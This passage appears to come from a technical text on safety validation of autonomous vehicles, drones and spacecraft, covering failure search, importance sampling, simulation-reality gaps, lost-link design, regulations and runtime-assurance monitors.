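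If the simulator is accurate, a single failure disproves the claim that the system responds correctly to every input. A search that finds no failures doesn't prove the claim, because it may have missed one. The 3/*n* bound doesn't apply, because a search doesn't draw its cases independently from the operational profile. Ten thousand attempts to cause a crash may be more reassuring than 10,000 ordinary flights, but they don't show that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000.

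### How a search works

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe the common elements of these searches. Suppose a drone must fly past a mast without coming within 5 metres of it:

1. A simulator runs the drone's control software in a simulated world and computes its path.
2. The search program controls the disturbances, which are the things in the drone's surroundings that can vary. Here, it sets the wind for each of the flight's 30 seconds.
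3. After each run, the program computes a score for how close the drone came to breaking the requirement. If the drone passed 12 metres from the mast, the score is 12 − 5 = 7. A negative score is a failure.
4. An optimiser uses the scores so far to propose the wind for the next run.

Suppose a gust in the tenth second lowers the score from 7 to 4, while the same gust in the twentieth second leaves it at 7. The optimiser will try stronger gusts around the tenth second, and may soon find one that pushes the drone to within 4 metres of the mast. Random testing would record the first flights as passes and would not use the difference in their scores to choose the next test.

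The search can also include non-physical disturbances. *PerturbationDrive* (2026), a tool for testing driver-assistance systems, can search over distortions of the camera picture as well as road scenarios. Because the search works by supplying inputs and observing the results, without knowledge of the system's internals, it can test neural networks that are far too large for any verifier.

### Looking for the most likely failure

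A search with enough control over the surroundings can almost always cause a failure, for example by making an oncoming car swerve into the test car's lane at the last moment. Engineers learn little from such a crash if it is extremely improbable and no driver could have avoided it. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) therefore looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure.

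Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of disturbance *x* in the current situation, the reward for a whole run is:

sum of log *p*(*x*) over all steps + *R* if the run ends in failure, or − *d* if it does not

Here *R* is a fixed bonus and *d* is the miss distance, which measures how far the run was from a failure. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so maximising the sum of their logarithms maximises the probability of the sequence. If the bonus is large enough, the program learns first to cause a failure and then to cause it with more likely disturbances. For example, if one violent gust has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and three moderate gusts have a probability of 1 in 5 each, the three together have a probability of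 1 in 125. If both sequences would cause a crash, the moderate gusts earn a higher reward because they are eight times as likely.

Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, the family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. They received it as compiled software whose internal state they couldn't see, so their program controlled the seeds of the simulator's random numbers. The same seeds always produce the same encounter, so the program could return to a promising moment by replaying the seeds that led there, and then try different ones.

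Each encounter lasted up to 50 steps of one second. The simulated pilots always followed the system's advice, after a delay of five seconds for the first instruction and three for later ones. The search controlled how they flew the rest of the time. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

The program ran 2,000 search iterations from each of 100 starting positions with two aircraft and found a near collision from 18 of them. With three aircraft and 1,000 iterations each, it found a near collision from 25 of 100 starting positions. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random sampling with the same computing time found none.

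The 18% overstates the chance of a near collision in flight, because the researchers chose risky starting positions and the search then made near collisions more likely. In separate simulations of almost six million encounters, the chance was about 1.7 in 10,000 for a later version of ACAS X.

In one failure, three converging aircraft received the same instruction to climb at the same rate, so they gained no vertical separation. This exposed a weakness in the design: the aircraft coordinate in pairs, and in rare cases each one receives conflicting messages from the other two. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it, which is some evidence that the search finds faults that matter. Many other failures required a pilot to turn very sharply or to fly against the system's advice before obeying it. The researchers judged these extremely unlikely in practice.

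The same method can compare two systems. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, in parallel, and rewarded the program for making one fail while the other succeeded. They searched from 2,700 starting positions for each type of failure, and found 10 from which only ACAS X failed and 22 from which only TCAS failed. Engineers deciding whether to send new software to a distant craft could use this method to look for situations in which only the new version fails.

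### Turning failures into a failure rate

The number of failures a search finds is not a failure rate, because it depends on how extensive the search is. The probability of the most likely failure is not a failure rate either. If that probability is one in a trillion, but a billion other sequences that cause failures are each about as likely, the total probability of failure is about one in 1,000.

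Importance sampling can produce a rate from tests that deliberately include too many dangerous cases. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of case *x* in real use and *q*(*x*) its probability in the tests. Each failure counts with a weight of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), which corrects for how much more often the tests include that case. With *N* runs:

estimated failure rate = (1/*N*) × sum of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over the runs that failed

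Suppose the drone meets a violent gust on one flight in 1,000, crashes in a tenth of those flights and never crashes otherwise. Its true crash rate is 1 in 10,000. In 10,000 ordinary simulated flights, a tester would expect one crash but have a 37% chance of seeing none. If the tester instead includes a gust in half the flights, about 500 end in a crash. Each crash has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 500 × 0.002/10,000, or 1 in 10,000. The typical error is about 4%, and matching it would take about 5 million ordinary flights.

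The tester can also reuse the results, without any new runs, if the operational profile changes. If violent gusts turn out to occur on one flight in 100, each crash has a weight of 0.02 and the estimate rises to 1 in 1,000.

Choosing *q* is difficult because the ideal *q* would produce only failures, in proportion to how often they really occur, and nobody knows those proportions in advance. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) describes adaptive methods that start with a rough *q* and use its samples to improve it. Failures from an earlier search can help in choosing the initial *q*.

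Now suppose the drone also crashes whenever someone sends it a false navigation signal, which happens on one flight in 2,000. The true crash rate is then about 6 in 10,000. If the tests never include false signals, the estimate stays at 1 in 10,000, and more runs only make the wrong estimate more precise. So *q* must be above zero for every case that can cause a failure.

A tiny *q* is hardly better. If one simulated flight in a million includes a false signal, 10,000 runs have only a 1% chance of including any. If one does occur, its weight of 500 adds 500/10,000, or 5%, to the estimate, which is then more than 80 times too high. Testers can prevent such extreme weights by drawing a tenth of their cases from the real distribution, since no weight can then exceed 10. But if nobody thought of false signals, they will be missing from *p* as well. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025)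 warns that stress testing and estimates of failure probability don't guarantee how a system will perform, because they may not cover every scenario.

### Altering messages inside the system

Testers can also create disturbances inside the machine. Many robots run several programs that exchange messages, such as a planner that sends speeds to a motor controller. In 2021, Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues, in *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems*, reported what happened when they altered the values in such messages. They recorded normal runs, replayed the messages in their original order, and changed individual values, for example by making a speed negative or replacing it with something that is not a number. (Dropped and delayed messages call for different tests.)

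The researchers then checked for crashed software and for violations of safety rules, such as a speed limit or a minimum frequency of messages. They reported results for nine systems. Five were proprietary: a platform for unmanned ground vehicles, a search and rescue robot, a robot that assists people, and two software layers that connect robot components. The other four were open-source systems for a robot arm, a small rover, a warehouse robot, and drones.

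The paper's table lists 75 distinct bugs, although its text gives different numbers for two of the systems. The researchers found 38 of these bugs only because they checked safety rules, and every system had at least one of those 38.

Some of these bugs were simple. A drone that keeps to a limit of 5 metres a second in each direction can still exceed that speed overall, because 4 metres a second north and 4 east combine to give 5.7. The researchers found this violation in the drone software even without altering any messages. In the ground-vehicle platform, a timing check led them to discover potential infinite loops, which could leave a machine stuck until an operator restarted it.

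Altered messages may never occur in use, so these counts don't measure how often the systems would fail. But dismissing such bugs is risky. The researchers found that the assistance robot could hit itself with its own arm and reported this to its developers, who did not fix it. The robot later hit itself in use and damaged the tool at the end of its arm beyond repair.

### Scores and requirements that mislead the search

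How well a search works depends on the score it uses. Suppose stronger gusts bring the drone closer to the mast, but above a certain strength they trigger an emergency landing that keeps it safe. An optimiser that makes only small changes may settle just below that strength, where every nearby option scores worse, even though a very different wind would cause a crash. Corso and colleagues therefore recommend methods that also explore very different conditions.

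Some failures give no warning. The two processes that stopped Remote Agent did not approach deadlock gradually in a way that a distance could measure. If every run scores the same until one fails, the optimiser cannot tell which runs are closer to failure and does little better than chance. Engineers may be able to devise a better score, such as how long each process has been waiting, but only if they already suspect that kind of fault.

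A computer must also be able to check the requirement. No finite run can show that a drone will never return home, so testers have to add a deadline, such as "return within 40 minutes". Zizyte and colleagues found that most of the systems they had tested lacked a safety specification precise enough to test. They derived some rules from documentation and normal behaviour, but may have missed others that the developers took for granted.

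Long communication gaps make the search harder because every additional step multiplies the number of possible sequences. The aircraft encounters had at most 50 steps, but a vehicle that makes one decision a minute makes 43,200 in 30 days. Starting from near-failures can shorten the search. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) presents Foresee, a method that looks for near-failures in driving simulations that ended safely and then makes small changes at those points. Many of the near-failures then became failures.

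The tester of a long-range vehicle could similarly start with a nearly empty battery or a nearly full memory. But a failure from such a state matters only if the vehicle can reach that state. Lee and colleagues could not tell whether aircraft would ever reach the starting positions for one of their near collisions.

### Whether simulated failures happen in reality

For a machine about to lose contact, a simulator that is gentler than reality is usually more dangerous than a harsher one, because it creates false confidence. A harsher simulator causes false alarms, but engineers can investigate those before departure.

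Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, checked simulated results on a test track. In their scenario, a driverless car turns right while a pedestrian crosses the road and hesitates. They simulated 1,294 versions, varying when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before stopping and how long they hesitated. In about 2%, the centres of the car and pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other, which the researchers counted as unsafe. They then repeated seven of the versions with a real car and a dummy pedestrian.

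The two versions that had failed in simulation were unsafe in five of eight track runs, including one in which the car hit the dummy. The five that had passed were safe in 14 of 15 runs. In the other run, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. The search was clearly useful, since the failures it found were unsafe on the track far more often than the 2% rate among simulated versions. But with only eight runs, the true share of failures that recur on the track could be from about 24% to 91%, and the study covered one manoeuvre by one car.

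The track runs also varied a lot, with the smallest distance ranging from 3.4 to 14.4 metres across five runs of one version. A single track run therefore isn't enough to tell whether a simulated failure was real. Doing more runs takes a lot of labour, as about eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day to complete around 25 runs.

Agreement was much worse in some tests of a learned driver. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained a neural network to steer a small car around obstacles using camera pictures from one room. They also built a driver with separate modules that detected obstacles with a laser-based depth sensor. They didn't search for failures but ran matched tests in simulation, in reality and in mixed reality, where a real car drives while a computer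 adds virtual objects to its sensor data. In three cases, the number of failed runs differed between simulation and reality:

| Driver and course | Simulation | Mixed reality | Reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, original room, hard course | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Neural network, new room | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Separate modules, original room, hard course | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

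On the other courses, neither driver failed in any of these settings. A search in this simulator would have found a failure that didn't occur in reality, and could have missed two kinds that did. The researchers traced the modular driver's failures to perception. When they gave it the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight real runs. The samples are tiny, and results from a toy car indoors may not apply to a taxi, but the errors in both directions show that a simulator doesn't necessarily overstate the risk of failure.

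Such comparisons are scarce. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies that measured or tried to reduce the gap between simulation and reality. Of these, 107 compared sensor data or perception, but more realistic images don't necessarily make a simulated car brake when the real one would. Only 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions, and only eight reported pass or fail results or how often the automated driving disengaged.

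Running the same simulator more often doesn't correct its errors. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hypothetical car that has 17 near misses in 500 real situations (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). Part of the difference may be due to chance, which more runs can reduce. But if the true rates are 3.4% in reality and 2.25% in the simulator, removing the difference requires a better simulator.

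Comparing simulated and real results is harder when failures are rare. If a car fails once in 10,000 situations, there is a 95% chance that it won't fail in 500 real ones. A simulator in which the car never fails would then appear to match reality perfectly. Zhao and his co-authors therefore want evidence about the quality of the simulator's physical models as well as a comparison of results.

### How much simulation can justify

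Some researchers doubt that current tests of driving systems can justify much confidence. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* that many methods unfairly reject systems by creating situations no car could handle, such as another vehicle cutting in too late for braking to prevent a crash. Other tests are too easy to distinguish careful driving from reckless driving, as when a car can pass a green light without changing speed.

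They also challenge two assumptions that let testers generalise from one test to others. One is that a system that passes a difficult test will pass easier ones. The other is that a system that completes a manoeuvre would also complete it if it started partway through. These assumptions did not hold for most of the eight open autopilots they tested. They conclude that it is currently "impossible to obtain strong enough guarantees" for essential properties of autopilots, and recommend designing them so that both assumptions hold.

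The first part of this critique is a good reason to check that a competent driver could have avoided each failure. Adaptive stress testing helps by favouring likely disturbances, but a likely situation can still be impossible to escape. The second part weakens claims of safety more, because a search that concentrates on extreme cases may overlook failures in milder ones, as Wan and Wang found. Neither part invalidates the avoidable failures that a search does find.

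The main argument for simulation is that the alternatives can be dangerous. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues point out that road tests expose other people to the failures testers are trying to find, while a simulator can reproduce rare hazards cheaply and as often as necessary. For example, it would be irresponsible to test whether a car stops for children by sending real children in front of it thousands of times.

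This is a strong argument for using simulation, but it doesn't make the results accurate. Testers can also study some hazards safely with a real vehicle. Fremont and colleagues' car hit a dummy, and mixed reality lets a real vehicle avoid virtual obstacles. Testers can therefore search widely in simulation, then physically repeat the most worrying failures where it is safe to find out which were false alarms. They also need to repeat some of the tests that the system passed in simulation, because it may fail them in reality.

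## How a system should behave when the link drops and returns

The simulated searches mostly varied wind, traffic and other conditions around a machine. The communication link is another of those conditions, and it can lose or reorder messages as well as go silent. Testers can examine its failures more thoroughly than those of weather or traffic, because a link carries separate messages that they can count. Five commands can reach a machine in 326 ways, counting every order of arrival and every combination of missing messages, and a test rig can try them all.

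### What a machine can know about its link

Each kind of link failure leaves the machine uncertain about something different:

| Failure | What the machine observes | What it cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | Silence | How long the silence will last |
| Loss of incoming messages only | Silence | Whether the operator can still see its reports |
| Loss of outgoing messages only | Commands, but no acknowledgement of its reports | How old the operator's picture of it is |
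| Delay | Messages with old time stamps | What the operator has decided since |
| Reordering | Message 7 before message 6 | Whether a missing message is late or lost |
| Duplication | The same command twice | Whether the operator meant to repeat it, unless commands carry numbers |
| False signals | Plausible messages or positions | Who sent them, unless it can authenticate them |
| Flickering | Short spells of contact | Whether contact will last long enough to finish an exchange |

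The first two failures look identical from on board, so a machine that hears nothing should normally keep reporting its position in case somebody is still listening.

More messages can't remove all of this uncertainty. If an operator sends "stop" and receives no acknowledgement, either the command or the acknowledgement was lost, and the operator can't tell which. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem, after two armies that must attack together but can communicate only through messengers whom the enemy may capture. No exchange of messages can guarantee that both sides act together. If one could, there would be a shortest such exchange. Its last message might be lost without the sender finding out, so the sender must act the same way whether or not it arrives. The receiver must then also act the same way without it, or the two sides would disagree. The exchange would therefore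 work without its last message, which means it wasn't the shortest.

Designers can partly avoid the problem by making permission to move expire. Suppose a machine may move only while it holds a permission that lasts 30 seconds, and the operator renews it every 10 seconds. If the operator stops renewing it, a machine that works as designed will stop within 30 seconds, even if no further message gets through. This depends on the machine's clock. A clock that drifts by 20 parts per million gains or loses 1.7 seconds a day, which hardly affects a 30-second permission, but after a month without correction it is wrong by 52 seconds.

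### Noticing the loss

A drone inspecting a power line beyond its operator's sight might rely on a short signal, called a heartbeat, that the ground station sends every second. If 5% of heartbeats go missing even in good reception, a drone that treats three missing heartbeats in a row as a lost link will raise a false alarm about every 2.3 hours. If it waits for six, false alarms will come about once in two years of flying, but at 15 metres a second the drone will travel another 45 metres before it reacts.

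These figures apply only if heartbeats go missing independently. In practice, losses cluster, for example when the drone passes behind a hill. If the link still loses 5% of heartbeats, but in unbroken spells averaging 20 seconds, the drone will miss six in a row about every nine minutes. A tester who drops each heartbeat independently would see almost none of these alarms.

A requirement for link loss needs two parts. The drone must start its lost-link procedure within six seconds of the last valid heartbeat, and it must not start the procedure more than an agreed number of times when testers replay the signal reception recorded along the real route.

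A flickering link can also trap the drone in a loop. If it turns for home whenever the link drops and resumes its task whenever the link returns, it may fly back and forth at the edge of coverage until its battery runs low. Waiting for 30 seconds of steady contact before resuming only makes each lap longer. Testers can place the edge of coverage across the route and check that the drone gives up after, say, two attempts.

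### Continuing without contact

A drone that loses its link should sometimes carry on. Inspecting the last 3 km of the line may be no more dangerous than flying home, and the operator has already approved it. But suppose the route also crosses the approach to a hospital's helicopter pad, where the drone has to hover until the operator tells it to proceed. A suitable requirement is that while the link is down, the drone starts only actions it already had permission for when the link dropped.

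Testers should cut the link just before the drone crosses the helicopter's path and again when it is halfway across. In the first case, the drone must not start crossing. In the second, hovering would leave it in the helicopter's path, so the permission must include finishing the crossing as well as starting it.

### A "proceed" that arrives after a "stop"

Suppose the drone is waiting at the crossing and can receive commands by satellite or by direct radio:

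| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The operator sends command 41, "proceed", by satellite. It expires at 10:00:30. |
| 10:00:20 | The operator hears that a helicopter is coming and sends command 42, "stop", by radio. |
| 10:00:21 | The drone receives command 42 and holds its position. |
| 10:00:50 | The drone receives command 41. |

A drone that obeys whichever command arrived last would now fly into the helicopter's path. Two rules prevent this. The drone ignores any command that has passed its expiry time, which excludes command 41 from 10:00:30 onwards. It also ignores any command numbered lower than one it has already received, which excludes command 41 as soon as command 42 arrives.

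Either rule would be enough here, but each can fail. If the drone's clock is 30 seconds slow, command 41 appears to arrive in time. If the drone restarts while hovering and loses the last number it received, command 41 looks new. Testers should repeat the sequence with a wrong clock, with a restart between the two commands, and with both.

If command 42 never arrives and command 41 arrives at 10:00:25, the drone crosses, because command 41 has not expired and the drone has received nothing newer. No on-board check of these messages could prevent this, because the drone has no information that the operator changed the decision. The expiry time still limits the danger, because the drone has to start by 10:00:30 and, if crossing takes 15 seconds, will be clear by 10:00:45. Until then, the operator has to keep the helicopter away unless the drone confirms that it has stopped.

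The numbers also prevent the drone from executing a duplicate command. If it receives "descend 10 metres" twice and obeys both times, it descends 20 metres. "Descend to 40 metres" is safer because repeating it changes nothing.

Under the numbering rule, the drone ignores a "stop" that arrives after a newer "proceed". Designers may want an exception for "stop", because where hovering is harmless, obeying every "stop" would usually only delay the drone. But someone who had recorded a genuine "stop" could then replay it to halt the drone at will. Authentication alone would not prevent this, because it shows only who created a message, not whether the message is fresh. The operator's equipment therefore has to authenticate the number and expiry time along with the command.

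### Reaching a safe state and staying there

A safe state is a condition that the system can reach and hold without causing harm until a person is available. It differs from one kind of machine to another:

| Machine | Usual safe state | What it depends on | Where it can be dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft | Safe mode: suspend non-essential work, face the sun, listen for Earth | Power and control of orientation | During an engine burn to enter orbit |
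| Underwater vehicle | Surface and call by radio | Buoyancy and open water above | Under ice, in a shipping lane, near an enemy |
| Drone | Fly home or land | Charge and a correct position | Over a crowd, or with false navigation signals |
| Car | Pull over and park | Free space at the roadside | In a tunnel or on an evacuation route |

Testers need to check that the machine can reach a safe state and stay in it for the longest expected loss of contact. Mars Global Surveyor reached its contingency orientation as designed, but its battery overheated in that position. A drone can hover for only minutes, so hovering can only be a temporary step toward a safe state.

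A timer can help a spacecraft recover from a lost link that its on-board software never detects. On 21 July 2023, controllers accidentally turned the antenna of NASA's Voyager 2 probe 2 degrees away from Earth, which cut the link in both directions. The probe was programmed to realign its antenna with Earth several times a year, and the next realignment, due on 15 October, would have ended the gap after 86 days without human action, provided it worked. Controllers restored contact after two weeks by transmitting a correction powerful enough for the misaligned antenna to pick up, then waited 37 hours to learn that it had worked. A timer helps only if it runs out before the harm becomes irreversible, so a wait of months, which Voyager 2 could survive, would have been too long for Mars Global Surveyor, which had only hours.

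Sometimes stopping is dangerous. In December 2010, Japan's Akatsuki probe was firing its engine to enter orbit around Venus while the planet blocked its radio signal. A faulty valve restricted the fuel supply, the probe swung out of position, and its software stopped the burn after less than three of the planned 12 minutes. Akatsuki flew past Venus and only entered orbit in December 2015. Stopping may still have been the right choice, because continuing with a damaged engine could have destroyed the probe. But the same response a week earlier would have done little harm, so testers have to trigger each fault in each phase of a mission.

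### When every machine stops at once

Stopping may be safe for a single car, but 500 cars that stop together can block a city. After a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco in December 2025, Koopman told Fortune that driverless cars generally stop and ask for remote help when they are unsure what to do. Waymo did not say how many cars stalled in its account of the backlog that followed, but KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, described "countless" stranded Waymos.

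Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, said some of the robotaxis were blocking others. It pointed out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff treat each car as a separate case. A stopped car can also cause the cars behind it to request help.

A backlog can grow quickly once requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. Suppose 20 people each answer one request a minute, or 1,200 an hour in total. If 1,500 requests arrive each hour, 600 are waiting after two hours, and a new request takes half an hour to reach the front of the queue. Cutting the number of requests by a fifth would prevent the backlog. Waymo's remedy of telling its cars about regional outages may therefore help a lot even if it removes only some of the requests. It won't help with a disruption that nobody has reported to the cars.

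As the outage continued and officials urged people to stay off the streets, Waymo paused its service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and update its training for first responders. Axios warned that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could obstruct the streets after an earthquake, flood or fire. Telling a fleet to pull over requires a working link, so if the phone network is also down, each car has to find a suitable place to stop by itself, without knowing which streets the fire engines need.

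*Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (Insurance Journal, 2025) reported that Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University, saw a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance. One testable rule would limit how many cars may stay stopped in a traffic lane for more than five minutes when a whole district loses remote help. A company could test its software against this rule with hundreds of simulated cars and a real or simulated help desk.

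### Coming back into contact

When the link returns, the messages queued during the gap may all arrive at once, and the operator may be working from outdated information. Suppose the inspection drone lost contact at 60 metres and then descended to 30 metres to avoid an aircraft. A queued command to descend 40 metres would now fly it into the ground.

When the link returns, a drone should first report where it is, what it did during the gap and which commands it executed. Each new command can include the number of the last report the operator saw, and the drone can reject the command if its situation has changed materially since that report. Testers can change the drone's height, charge or task during a gap, release the queued commands and check that it executes none of them before the operator has confirmed its current state.

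A second control station may have taken over while the link was down, and the first may still be sending commands. To prevent both from steering the drone, each handover can increase a control number included in every command, and the drone can ignore commands with a lower number than the latest.

A fleet can overload its network if its machines all reconnect at once. If 1,000 machines call in during the same second, some calls will fail, and if the machines whose calls failed all retry ten seconds later, their calls will collide again. If each machine instead waits a random time of up to five minutes, about three will call each second.

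### What the rules require of weapons

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, used to include a rule about lost links. The rule, in the 2012 version, applied to semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. These weapons engage only targets that an operator has selected, and the rule barred them from selecting and engaging new ones by themselves if communications degraded or failed. A tester could check this by cutting the link, presenting a target that nobody had selected and seeing whether the weapon engaged it.

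The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current version, doesn't include that rule. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to keep to limits of time, area and other constraints that match their commanders' intentions. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or obtain further input from an operator, and without a link it can only end the engagement. But an autonomous weapon that stays within its limits doesn't have to stop merely because it has lost contact.

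The omission may matter less than it seems, because a semi-autonomous weapon meant to choose its own targets after losing its link would have an autonomous mode, and most weapons with such a mode need approval from senior officials. Still, the old clause prohibited that behaviour, while the present text relies on officials to classify the weapon correctly and review it.

Jamming also complicates the directive's category of "operator-supervised" weapons, which are designed to let an operator end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Once an enemy jams the link, the operator can no longer do so, even though the design has not changed. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the directive still lists degraded communications, jamming and false signals among the possible causes of failure. The directive also specifies that minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets".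 Holding fire is not always safe, since a defensive weapon that stops when its link fails may let an incoming missile through.

The defence journal War on the Rocks argues that autonomous weapons are becoming more important because forces may have to fight without reliable communications. It rejects talk of a human "in the loop", since even existing conventional weapons lack continuous oversight, and instead emphasises the human judgement that authorises force before a weapon is deployed. This fairly describes many missiles, which nobody can recall after launch, but a missile flies for only minutes towards a target that someone chose. The longer a weapon searches for its own targets, the more the situation can change after that judgement, so evidence from a short flight gives little reason for confidence in a long patrol.

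A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. By early December, no updated version appeared to be public. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover a whole "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. The links between those steps would then be parts of the weapon, and testers would have a stronger reason to treat a failed link as a weapon fault. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours a more limited update of the definitions.

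### Rules for drones and ships

In the United States, the ordinary rules for small commercial drones require the crew to keep the aircraft in sight unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes an exception. In August 2025, the FAA proposed rules, known as Part 108, for routine flights out of sight. They would allow drones of up to 1,320 pounds to fly as high as 400 feet (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025, *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule*). *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December 2026 that the final version was still under government review, four days before its legal deadline.

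Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would in some circumstances have to give way to these drones. A drone that has lost its link should therefore behave predictably, because a pilot who has to avoid it needs to know where it is going. Ryan also notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for communications and collision avoidance between crewed aircraft and drones.

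European Union product rules from 2019 require several classes of small drone to have a reliable and predictable way either to recover a lost link or to end the flight with less risk to people and other aircraft. Before anyone can test this, the manufacturer has to define "predictable" in figures, such as the longest delay before the drone reacts and the furthest it may stray from its announced route.

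Rules for autonomous ships are less settled. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations' shipping agency, planned to adopt a voluntary code in May 2026 and bring a binding one into effect in 2032. Drafts of the voluntary code include a "fallback state" that a ship enters when it can no longer operate within its approved limits. A large ship takes kilometres to stop, and a drifting ship endangers others in a busy strait, so its fallback state may have to be a slow, steady course to open water.

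### Creating realistic loss

Jamming is generally illegal because it disrupts other people's equipment, so testers need authorised sites. At Jammertest, an annual event on the Norwegian island of Andøya, public authorities jam and falsify satellite navigation signals so companies can see how their equipment responds. Military ranges can also jam command links.

A cheaper option is a delay emulator, a program that sits between two computers and interferes with the messages they exchange. One of these, netem, is part of the Linux operating system and can delay, duplicate and reorder messages, and drop them singly or in bursts. If a procedure consists of 40 messages, testers can run it 40 times and cut the link after a different message each time. They can also use a model checker to examine every order of arrival that a model of the procedure allows.

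In a planned blackout, the operators stop answering for as long as the expected gap, while observers watch through a separate channel and intervene only to prevent real harm. The observers' channel must not give the machine any help that it would lack in a real gap, such as a time signal.

The main objection to all these methods is that planned link losses are simpler than real ones. A planned blackout starts at a known time, usually with a charged battery and a rested crew, and often affects one link while everything else works. Real losses often share a cause with another problem, as when the San Francisco power failure disabled both traffic signals and phone networks.

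A shared cause can make a dangerous combination far more common than you would expect from testing each condition separately. Suppose a vehicle loses its link in 1% of hours and meets a severe storm in 1% of hours. If the two were independent, they would coincide in one of every 10,000 hours. If storms cause half of the link losses, they coincide in one of every 200 hours, 50 times as often.

Planned tests remain useful, because a drone that obeys an expired command in a planned test has a real fault. Testers can also make the loss of contact more realistic by starting it without warning, combining it with its likely causes, and replaying recordings of real interruptions. But engineers usually receive a machine's onboard recordings only if it regains contact, so the available recordings omit many of the worst losses. For example, they lack anything MAVEN may have recorded after its last transmission.

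## On-board monitors that take over from a failing system

A runtime monitor is an on-board check that observes a system in operation and can override it. It works while the machine is out of contact, whereas testing, proof and simulation all take place beforehand. The monitor is part of an arrangement engineers call runtime assurance, which also includes a complex controller that cannot be fully verified, a simple backup controller that can, and a switch that passes control between the two.

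In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, the computer scientist Lui Sha explains the principle using sorting as an example. Suppose you have a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify and a slow one that you have proved correct. You let the fast program rearrange a list, but not add, delete or change any items. A checker then goes through the result once to confirm that it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, even if the fast program orders the list at random.

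A steering command is harder to check because there may be no agreed right answer. Sha's solution is to check whether the backup could still keep the vehicle safe after the command, which is easier. If it could, the monitor allows the command, even if it is a poor one.

### Why the complex controller no longer has to be safe

Call a state recoverable if the backup can keep the system safe from that state onwards. The argument for runtime assurance then has four premises:

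1. The system starts in a recoverable state.
2. At each check, the monitor correctly works out whether the system is certain to be in a recoverable state at the next check, whatever the complex controller does in the meantime.
3. If it isn't certain, the switch gives control to the backup at once, and nothing the complex controller does can prevent this.
4. The backup keeps the system safe from every state in which it receives control.

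If all four hold, the system stays safe. It is recoverable at every check, and the backup takes over unless it will still be recoverable at the next one. Safety therefore doesn't depend on the complex controller, which may be a neural network, a new update or a person. The reasoning is the same as in an invariant-set proof, but engineers have to prove it only for the backup and the monitor, so they can replace the complex controller without repeating the proof.

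A system can become unrecoverable before it crashes. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. The car hasn't hit anything, but no backup can save it, so the monitor has to switch to the backup much earlier.

### Working out when to switch

Suppose a delivery vehicle never exceeds 10 metres a second, and its backup does nothing except brake. The brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond and then slow the vehicle by 4 metres per second squared:

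stopping distance = 10 × 0.5 + 10²/(2 × 4) = 5 + 12.5 = 17.5 metres

The monitor checks the distance to the nearest obstacle every 0.1 seconds, and the vehicle can cover 1 metre between checks. Its sensor can overestimate the distance by up to 2 metres. An obstacle that appears to be 20.5 metres away may therefore be only 18.5 metres away, and 17.5 metres away by the next check. The monitor has to switch as soon as the reading falls to 20.5 metres.

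For a stationary obstacle that the sensor detects in time, on a road with normal grip, the vehicle always stops, however bad its main controller is. Other conditions break the guarantee:

| Condition | What goes wrong | Speed at impact, at worst |
|---|---|---|
| Ice reduces braking to 1 m/s² | The backup needs 50 metres to brake instead of 12.5 | 8.7 m/s |
| A person steps out 12 metres ahead | The backup receives control too late to stop, even if the monitor switches at once | 6.6 m/s |
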